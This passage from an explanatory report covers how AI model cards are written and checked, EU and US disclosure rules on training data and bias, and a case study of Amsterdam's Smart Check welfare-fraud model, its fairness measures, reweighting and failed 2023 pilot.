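Writing documentation can be worthwhile if it prompts people to discuss a decision before making it. In a study of Wikipedia communities, participants used a toolkit to compare the values of different people affected by a model and weigh trade-offs in its design. The researchers found that this led to better-informed decisions. A developer can both write the document and hold the discussion, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the benefit.

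Noticing a problem does little good if the people who notice it have no power to act. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study in which people who worked on data labels understood that identity is complex, but their organisation still sorted people into mutually exclusive racial categories. Business demands largely determined what the organisation documented. This is a good reason to connect documentation to a decision. For example, a company could require a named manager to read the results for each group and either approve the release or send the model back.

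### Why developers leave things out

A company that never tests its model has no bad results to report, which is also a problem with NIST's draft templates. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could increase a company's liability and make lawsuits more likely. They also think that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data.

Companies cite competition more openly. Anthropic replied to 27 of the 100 questions in the index that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Google argued that details of its training data could help people tamper with it, and that figures on computing power could expose trade secrets.

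Trade secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding some information than for withholding the rest. A list of data sources could help a competitor build a similar model, but it is much harder to see how the error rate for women over 65 would help. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor excuse for withholding results by group.

Mamirov and colleagues note that thorough documentation also needs dedicated staff and cooperation between teams that normally work apart. According to Winecoff and Bogen, practitioners often feel that good documentation counts for less in their evaluations and promotions than work on the product. Some leave out ethical concerns because they feel unqualified to predict how strangers will use a model, or because they worry that a long list of concerns will give readers a false sense of security.

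But companies in the same industry make very different choices, as IBM's score of 95 and Mistral's 18 show. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. Large buyers may therefore get better documentation by asking for it. This helps patients or job applicants assessed with a model less, because they seldom buy it themselves.

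The case for mandatory disclosure is that it would make candor much less of a disadvantage. If every company had to test the same groups and publish the results, a company that looked for problems would no longer look worse than one that did not. Voluntary documentation also seems unlikely to improve on its own, since the most-downloaded models are no better documented than others in the top 500. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

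A legal duty may not be enough. Winecoff and Bogen warn that people who document mainly to comply with rules can overlook ethical problems that the rules do not cover. Mamirov and colleagues argue that a single international standard would take a long time to agree on and might require only the minimum that everyone would accept. A vague duty to "describe risks of bias" would probably produce more of the vague warnings that developers already write, so a useful rule would have to specify the required content in detail.

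Mandatory publication also cannot show that a document is true. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that outsiders cannot confirm that an inspector examined the same system they are using, or that a published test transcript is complete. An independent auditor with confidential access could check both. The auditor could also examine the training data without publishing it, which would address most of the trade-secret objection. Audits cost money and would burden small developers most, so it seems sensible to require them first for models that affect people's health, liberty or income.

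### How to check a card

A deployer can run the following checks without waiting for an auditor, using only the card, access to the model and some labelled cases.

1. **Trace each claim to a test.** For every statement about fairness or accuracy, look for the test data, the groups, the number of cases and the error rate. Treat a statement without a test as an opinion. Check the settings too, because Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, note that AI companies may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark.

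2. **Rerun one group result.** Choose a group that the planned use could harm, and test the model on cases from your own work, which it is less likely to have seen in training. Suppose the card gives a 5% error rate for people over 65, and you test 100 cases. If the card is right, you would still find eight or more errors about 13% of the time, so eight errors are no reason to reject it. You would find 12 or more less than 1% of the time. In that case, either the published figure is wrong or your cases differ from the developer's, and you should not rely on the figure until you know which.

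3. **Look for untested groups.** List the groups among the people on whom you will use the model before you read the results, then cross off each group that has its own error rate and a reasonable number of cases. Keep women over 65 on the list if the card gives a result only for women. Ask the developer about the missing groups, since it may have results that it did not publish.

4. **Compare version dates.** Check that the developer tested the version you will use, and did so after its last major change. Many cards fail this check. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result of any kind that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Take particular care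 with quantised models, which are compressed copies that may behave differently from the original. Wu and colleagues recommend that their cards name the original model and the method of compression. If you download a model, you can compare its files with the developer's checksums, which are short codes that change if a file changes. If you use it over the internet, ask the provider for the exact version and repeat the test in step 2 after every update.

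## What laws and public buyers require

A deployer who finds a gap in a model card can ask the provider to fill it, but the provider can often refuse. The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation mandatory. It already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and it will require providers of "high-risk" systems to check their data for bias and document the results.

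A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or deciding who gets public benefits, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check. The model that sorted tenants' emails in an earlier example would probably be in neither group, so under these rules its developer would not have to look for tenants missing from the training data.

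### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It came into force six days before that date.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and training summaries for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias |
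| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Training summaries for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Many systems will remain exempt from the high-risk duties after these dates. A company that starts selling a CV-screening system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and perhaps to delay major corrections. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

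### What providers of high-risk systems must do

The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out the main data requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. Together they apply to every step of a representation review.

| Step of the review | What the provider must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
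| Choose the groups | Consider the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used | Which groups to count, and whether to check intersections |
| Measure the gaps | Use "sufficiently representative" data, and identify gaps that prevent compliance | The standard of comparison and the acceptable shortfall |
| Test the effect | Document accuracy for specific groups, and the metrics used for potentially discriminatory impacts | The measure of fairness, the number of test cases and the largest acceptable difference |
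| Find the cause | Examine the data for possible biases, and set out assumptions about what the data measure | How to distinguish one cause from another |
| Correct it | Take "appropriate measures" against the biases found | Which correction to use, and how much bias may remain |
| Document what remains | Write technical documentation and instructions for use | When deployers must see results by group |
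| Test in use | Plan how to evaluate performance after sale | Whether to report that performance by group |

Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not specify whether the data should match the population, give groups equal shares or meet a minimum count. This leaves the most important choice to the provider. The Commission's own summary of the article does not clarify the requirement, because it omits "sufficiently" and adds that data must be "free of errors", which the binding text requires only "to the best extent possible".

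A provider may also meet the standard by combining datasets that would each fail alone. This makes sense for counting people, but Shen, Raji and Chen found that pooling dissimilar medical sources can make a model less accurate for the worst-off group. A provider could therefore strengthen its claim that its data is representative while making the system less accurate for that group. This is one reason to read the data requirement together with the requirement to report accuracy by group.

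The duty to state what the data are supposed to measure may prove more useful than the wording on representation. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used cost as a stand-in for illness. A provider who had to write down and defend that assumption would have been more likely to notice the problem than one who only counted Black patients.

### Who gets to see the results

Annex IV requires documentation of "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups" on whom the system is meant to be used, but this documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products. Deployers get the instructions for use, which under the European Commission's *Article 13* must give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". So a regulator could hold a table of error rates by age and sex that an employer using the system has never seen.

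Other parts of Article 13 limit how much a provider can leave out. The instructions must be complete and correct, and they must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or put fundamental rights at risk. A provider that knows its system fails older applicants would struggle to justify leaving that out. Because the requirement also covers foreseeable circumstances, a provider that skipped an obvious test would have a weaker excuse than under NIST's draft templates.

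The Omnibus adds a duty that applies when one company turns another's product into a high-risk system, for example by adapting a general document-sorting tool to rank job applicants. The original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should change its product into a high-risk system, and many suppliers will presumably add that to their terms.

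### The missing standards

Technical standards could fill in much of what the law leaves open. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, have been drafting one on managing bias and another on the quality and governance of datasets. Once such a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The EU gave delays in standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A provider preparing now has to make its own choices and defend them. Annex IV allows for this and requires the provider to describe in detail the solutions it adopted where it did not apply a listed standard. A written standard of comparison, with the reference population and minimum counts, would be a good start on that description.

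### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts using some group labels that a review needs. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories", which organisations may not process without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to check.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the original AI Act's exception allowing the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. That exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*), which also covers deployers of those systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission already applies, so providers can test for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

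The organisation must show that the processing is strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
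- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid these conditions, since the result is still a record of someone's supposed ethnicity. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a provider from giving labelled records to an outside auditor. A developer who deletes the labels after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to test the next version.

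These are reasonable protections for people who never asked to have their ethnicity recorded. But they make it harder to test repeatedly, as a system that changes every few months needs. For organisations other than providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a is also only a permission and creates no duty to look for bias.

### What providers of general-purpose models must publish

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models must publish the summary but are exempt from the first two duties unless EU law classes the model as posing systemic risk.

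None of these documents covers bias in much detail. The list for regulators, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, includes methods to detect "identifiable biases, where applicable". The list for companies building on the model, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, covers the type, origin and curation of the data but has no entry for bias. Those companies are also entitled to enough information for a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, which could include bias, though the provider may protect its trade secrets.

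The public summary has to follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. The template serves that aim only in part:

- Providers give the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models could tick it even if one had 10,000 times as much text as the other.
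- They describe the languages in the data, which is more than many companies disclosed to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.
- They describe regional or demographic characteristics of the data as a whole only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give.
- For pages they scraped themselves, they describe the content, including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. They also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies.
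- They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

The list of domains may be the most useful part for a reviewer. An outsider could sample pages from those sites and apply the methods Basu and colleagues used to find which countries web captions mention. The sample would not show which pages the provider's filters removed, because the template does not require the provider to compare the data before and after filtering.

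According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summary is therefore compulsory, unlike a model card, but a provider can complete it without measuring performance for any group.

### What deployers must do

Providers are responsible for most of the work on data. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works, among other duties. If deployers control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

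Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to cover how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, human oversight, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change. After the Omnibus, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of an existing assessment done under data protection law.

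The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, even though the ranking system is high-risk. It also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, which leaves out many medical devices.

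An assessment of this kind addresses integration-level risk more directly than anything the provider writes, because it describes the deployer's own process and the people in it. But the deployer can complete it without testing the system on any of its own cases. The deployer must consider the provider's instructions when judging the risks, so if those instructions omit results by group, the assessment may omit them too.

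*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that member states may require more of public bodies. But it treats providers' duties as fully harmonised, because they are meant to let AI products circulate freely in the EU. If that reading is right, a national government could require its own agencies to test a system on local cases, but could not easily impose stricter data rules on the company that built it.

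### Disclosure rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the summary must cover twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) says these include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. None of the twelve is about demographic groups or bias, so the law helps a representation review only indirectly.

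Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn AB 2013, California's AI training data disclosure law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, gave the deadline for outside briefs as 22 July and expected a ruling later in the year.

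Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, came much closer to the EU's approach. It required developers of systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to give deployers information on training data, known limitations and tests for discrimination, and it required deployers to assess the systems' impact. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes.

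A federal health rule finalised at the end of 2023 applied a similar idea to predictive tools that come with certified health-record software. Developers had to let users see facts about each tool, such as how well its training data represented different groups and how the developer had tested it for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. A developer in Colorado or in health care should therefore check the current text of either rule before relying on it.

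### What "unbiased AI" means in federal purchasing

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as model, system or data cards.

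"Bias" here means a political or ideological slant in a model's answers. Anti-discrimination law instead covers treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex and, in some areas, apparently neutral rules that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. A model could give balanced answers about immigration and still rank immigrants' job applications too low, or rank the applications fairly but give slanted answers. Anthropic's system card reports separate tests for political even-handedness and stereotypes, and a buyer needs both results.

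The two meanings can also conflict. The order lists manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as an example of the ideology it opposes. If a supplier rebalances its data so that a model stops describing every engineer as a man, the supplier might think it is correcting a bias, while an agency might think it is introducing one. The supplier could better defend the change by showing the imbalance it found, the reference population it used and the effect on accuracy.

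### Too vague, too costly or too weak

Companies complain that disclosure laws are unclear and expensive. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported that xAI, in its motion against the California law, argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague, took valuable trade secrets without compensation and would "gut the AI industry". The last claim is hard to believe, since CAIDP says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. But the European Union partly supports the complaint about cost. It concluded that the late standards and regulators had made the burden "heavier than expected", and it now lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified technical documentation form.

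Some vagueness is unavoidable. The results of Alloula and colleagues suggest that requiring the same ratio for every system would waste money in some cases and protect nobody in others. Regulators could instead require each provider to state, before testing, its reference population, its minimum count for each group and the largest difference in error rates it will accept. A provider could still choose badly, but outsiders with access to the documentation could explain what was wrong with its choices.

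The argument that the rules are too weak is more persuasive. A CV-screening system might wrongly reject an applicant because it is poor at judging careers with long breaks. The provider may have measured that error and reported it only to regulators. The employer has no duty to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, and if the design went on sale before December 2027, the provider may have had no duty to examine its data either. The public summary of the underlying language model would list web domains. Each organisation could have complied with the law without anyone having to test the system on people like the applicant.

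More disclosure would help with only part of this. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the California law, argues that transparency lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. But a rejected applicant did not choose the system and can do little with a list of datasets. The Omnibus is more promising because it lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator. They could then compare it with complaints from people the system rejected.

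Public buyers can already set their own requirements by contract. A city buying a system to prioritise benefit claims can make payment depend on receiving error rates for named groups, with the number of test cases and the confidence intervals. It can also reserve the right to test the system on the city's past cases and to cancel the contract if the results are worse than promised. Smaller buyers could copy these terms or buy jointly.

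## A careful review that did not hold in use: Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built its own model, called Smart Check, to check welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias and corrected the bias it found. In a live pilot in 2023, the model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city dropped it.

Outsiders know the details because the city gave journalists its code and documents. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the newsroom Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data. The officials then sent back the totals, as *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the newsroom's report, explains. Such access is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that governments have deployed.

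### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to decide which applications to investigate, while people would still investigate and make the final decision on benefits.

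In its internal documents, Amsterdam aimed to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city mainly hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

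The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. None of the inputs recorded gender, nationality or age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score.

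Smart Check was trained on records of 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with these records. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

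### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse published these results for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means that the model flagged an application that did not warrant an investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
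| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged share | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that it was harder on Dutch ones. The explanation lies in the base rates, which can be worked out from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not warrant investigation:

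$$\frac{17.7}{43.9} \approx 40\% \qquad\qquad \frac{13.7}{25.9} \approx 53\%$$

So about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation worthy". The results per 1,000 people in each group were roughly as follows.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation, and flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Warranted investigation, and missed | 243 | 261 |
| Did not warrant it, but flagged | 177 | 137 |
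| Did not warrant it, and not flagged | 226 | 393 |

A flag was more often right for non-Dutch applicants only because a larger share of them had the "investigation worthy" label. If their base rate had been 47%, as it was for Dutch applicants, and their true and false positive rates had stayed the same, about 45% of the flags on them would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants.

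The base rates also depend on the subjective labels. Suppose that investigators had wrongly given the "investigation worthy" label to one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants who had it. About 35 of the 354 correct flags would then be errors, raising the wrongly flagged share from 33% to 40%, the same as for Dutch applicants. This was the only measure on which non-Dutch applicants seemed better off, and label errors of that size would erase the difference.

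### Why the city chose false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigations can be distressing and it wanted to spread the burden of needless ones evenly across groups. It rejected the wrongly flagged share because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its overall effect on vulnerable people.

*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, also gives a practical argument for this choice. Calculating a false positive share requires only the size of the group and the number of people wrongly flagged. Calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged people did nothing wrong, which is hard to find out if nobody investigates them.

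But the measure can miss a disparity when base rates differ. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the city would have counted it as fair. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant, because innocent people made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

The Handbook's decision tree for choosing a measure includes the question "Do you trust the labels?" The false positive measures are all on the "yes" branch. Answering "no" leads to counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the model's answer would change if, for example, the person's ethnicity were different. Given what the city said about its labels, "no" seems the better answer. The choice still would not have been easy, because counterfactual fairness requires a map of causes, and the Handbook acknowledges that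 experts rarely agree on one.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

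The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' errors were skewed in the opposite direction, towards women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, using a method similar to the group-and-label weights described earlier. It gave more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and to non-Western applicants labelled not worth investigating, and less weight to the opposite combinations. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

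Lighthouse found that the correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share wrongly flagged, a change that the city's chosen measure did not show. Lighthouse calls such a trade-off between fairness measures mathematically guaranteed. That overstates the impossibility result, but reweighting alone was unlikely to avoid the trade-off.

The first model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for non-parents, and reweighting widened the gap. Since nationality was not an input, the new weights could help non-Western applicants only by changing how the 15 inputs affected the score. That also changed the scores of other applicants with similar assets, addresses or benefit histories.

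### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model over a few months, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that both of the model's earlier biases had reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also caused more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

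A project overview by the City of Amsterdam is more favourable. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because it is unclear what the city compared the model with. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications. The article published by the Pulitzer Center says that a person also reviewed each application. If Lighthouse is right about this, both accounts compare the model with caseworkers who judged different applicants at a different time. Lighthouse's account still deserves more weight, because Lighthouse has published the figures and code behind it.

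### The threshold

The clearest technical fault was the threshold of 0.56. Lighthouse concludes from the large number of false positives that the threshold was too low, and blames the training data, which had a far higher share of suspicious cases than the applications the model was used on.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. If only the base rate differs between training and use, then

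$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{\text{base-rate odds in use}}{\text{base-rate odds in training}}$$

Suppose that 50% of the training cases warranted investigation but only 7% of live applications did. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 (0.56 ÷ 0.44). The base-rate odds are 1 in the training data and 0.075 (0.07 ÷ 0.93) in use. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, so a live application with that score would have only a 9% chance of warranting investigation. An application would need a score of 0.93 to have a 50% chance.

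These numbers are only illustrative, because 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows how many they should have flagged. The direction of the error is still clear, and the city could have raised the threshold without retraining the model.

### Why the bias reversed

A low threshold explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why its errors shifted from one group to another. Lighthouse does not claim to know the reason, and several explanations are plausible.

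The reweighting may have overcorrected, and the mix of applicants may also have changed. If fewer Dutch applicants had warranted investigation in 2023 than in earlier years, their false positive share would have risen even if the model had flagged innocent applicants at the same rate as before. Comparing the first model on old applications with the reweighted model on new ones cannot separate these explanations, because both the model and the applicants differ.

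Some of the change could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would be about 4%. So the city may be right to call its bias analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive result does not show that the model was safe to use.

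The evidence has other limits. Lighthouse had to trust the totals the city sent, although it saw no sign of tampering and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

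### What each step of the review could have shown

**Choosing the groups.** The city told reporters that its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children, even though an earlier scoring system used in Amsterdam had treated parenthood as a risk factor. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women. The pilot was probably too small to test many such combinations.

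**Measuring who was missing.** The training set came entirely from investigations, so it left out people whom nobody had thought worth investigating, who made up most applicants. Counting people by sex or nationality might have turned up nothing wrong, despite this larger gap. Comparing the share of suspicious cases in the training data with the share among all applicants would have exposed the gap and the risk to the threshold.

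**Testing the effect.** This step worked. The city found a serious disparity by nationality before the model affected anyone, and the comparison with caseworkers showed that the old process was biased too.

The published accounts do not show that the city found out why the disparity arose. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because of the language, or investigators may have judged them more harshly. The city could have asked two investigators to judge the same applications separately, with names and nationalities hidden. Frequent disagreement would have shown that the labels were unreliable, and a change in the results once nationality was hidden would have pointed to bias.

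The city reweighted the data without first showing that biased labels had caused the disparity. If it had repeated the test for every group and on several measures, it would have seen that parents fared worse and that the gap in the share of people wrongly flagged had widened.

The pilot revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on them, but some applicants faced needless investigations. Another trial without consequences for applicants, using the reweighted model on applications from early 2023, might have revealed the same problems.

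### What the public register says

The remaining step is documentation. Before the pilot, Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the national Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives the purpose, the kinds of data used and the role of human staff, and lists the assessments the city carried out. It is more informative than many of the model cards described earlier, but its main claims conflict with what Lighthouse found in the pilot.

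| Claim in the register | Lighthouse's finding in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics | It wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones |
| It judges which applications to investigate better than staff do | It was hardly any better |
| It makes unnecessary investigations less common | Investigations increased, and too many of the flags were wrong |

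The first claim also goes further than the city's own evaluation, which was inconclusive about whether the model discriminated. The entry lists the algorithm as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but still describes the pilot in the present tense and omits its results. The city last changed the page in September 2025, nearly two years after deciding to end the pilot.

The claims may have been a fair summary of the tests when the city wrote them. A reader today would learn that Amsterdam had a fairer and more accurate model and stopped using it, but not why, which is the most useful part of the record for another city considering a similar system. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, examined the ten largest Dutch municipalities and concluded that their public information about algorithms falls short.

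### Whether the city should have stopped

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients, was the strongest early opponent. In March 2022 it told the city to abandon the project. The council objected to using age as a risk factor and argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

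De Zwart advised the city to stop in November 2023. He thought the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. He has also asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

The Smart Check team wanted about another year to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended the project that month because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

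No test could have given him certainty, and caseworkers had never had to meet that standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that dropping it meant going back to a process with its own biases. That is a good reason to examine the caseworkers, but it only weakly supports keeping the model, because the pilot had not clearly shown that Smart Check found more of the right cases. The city therefore had no clear benefit to set against the risk of treating people unfairly.

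The first test had already suggested that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

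## How integration creates unfairness that a model review misses, and how to test for it

Amsterdam's tests before the pilot covered Smart Check's scores on past applications, so they could not show what would happen once the model scored new applicants and its threshold determined who was investigated. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels at which AI can treat people unfairly.

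| Level | What a reviewer examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How outputs differ by group | Speech recognition makes more mistakes for speakers of African American Vernacular English |
| System | How outputs affect decisions inside an organisation | A court relies on the faulty transcript |
| Society | How many such decisions add up | The same people do worse with employers, schools and landlords that all use one model |

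Whether a problem arises in the model or in its integration affects who can find it. A provider can test speech recognition on recordings, but only the court can find out whether its clerks correct the transcripts.

Most of the experiments below concern hiring, because a researcher can easily give a model the same CV under two names. The mechanisms also apply in clinics, banks and welfare offices, though the effects there may be larger or smaller.

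### A new population or threshold

Suppose a model flags 70% of real positives and 25% of real negatives, and both rates stay the same wherever an organisation uses it. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases in two places.

| | Half of cases positive | 7% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 3,500 | 490 |
| Negatives flagged | 1,250 | 2,325 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 26% | 83% |

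The provider's card would be accurate at both locations, but staff who learned to trust the flags at the first would usually be wrong to trust them at the second. Who is wrongly flagged also depends on where the deployer uses the model. If a city runs it mainly in districts where many immigrants live, immigrants will face most of the needless investigations, even if the false positive rate is the same for everyone.

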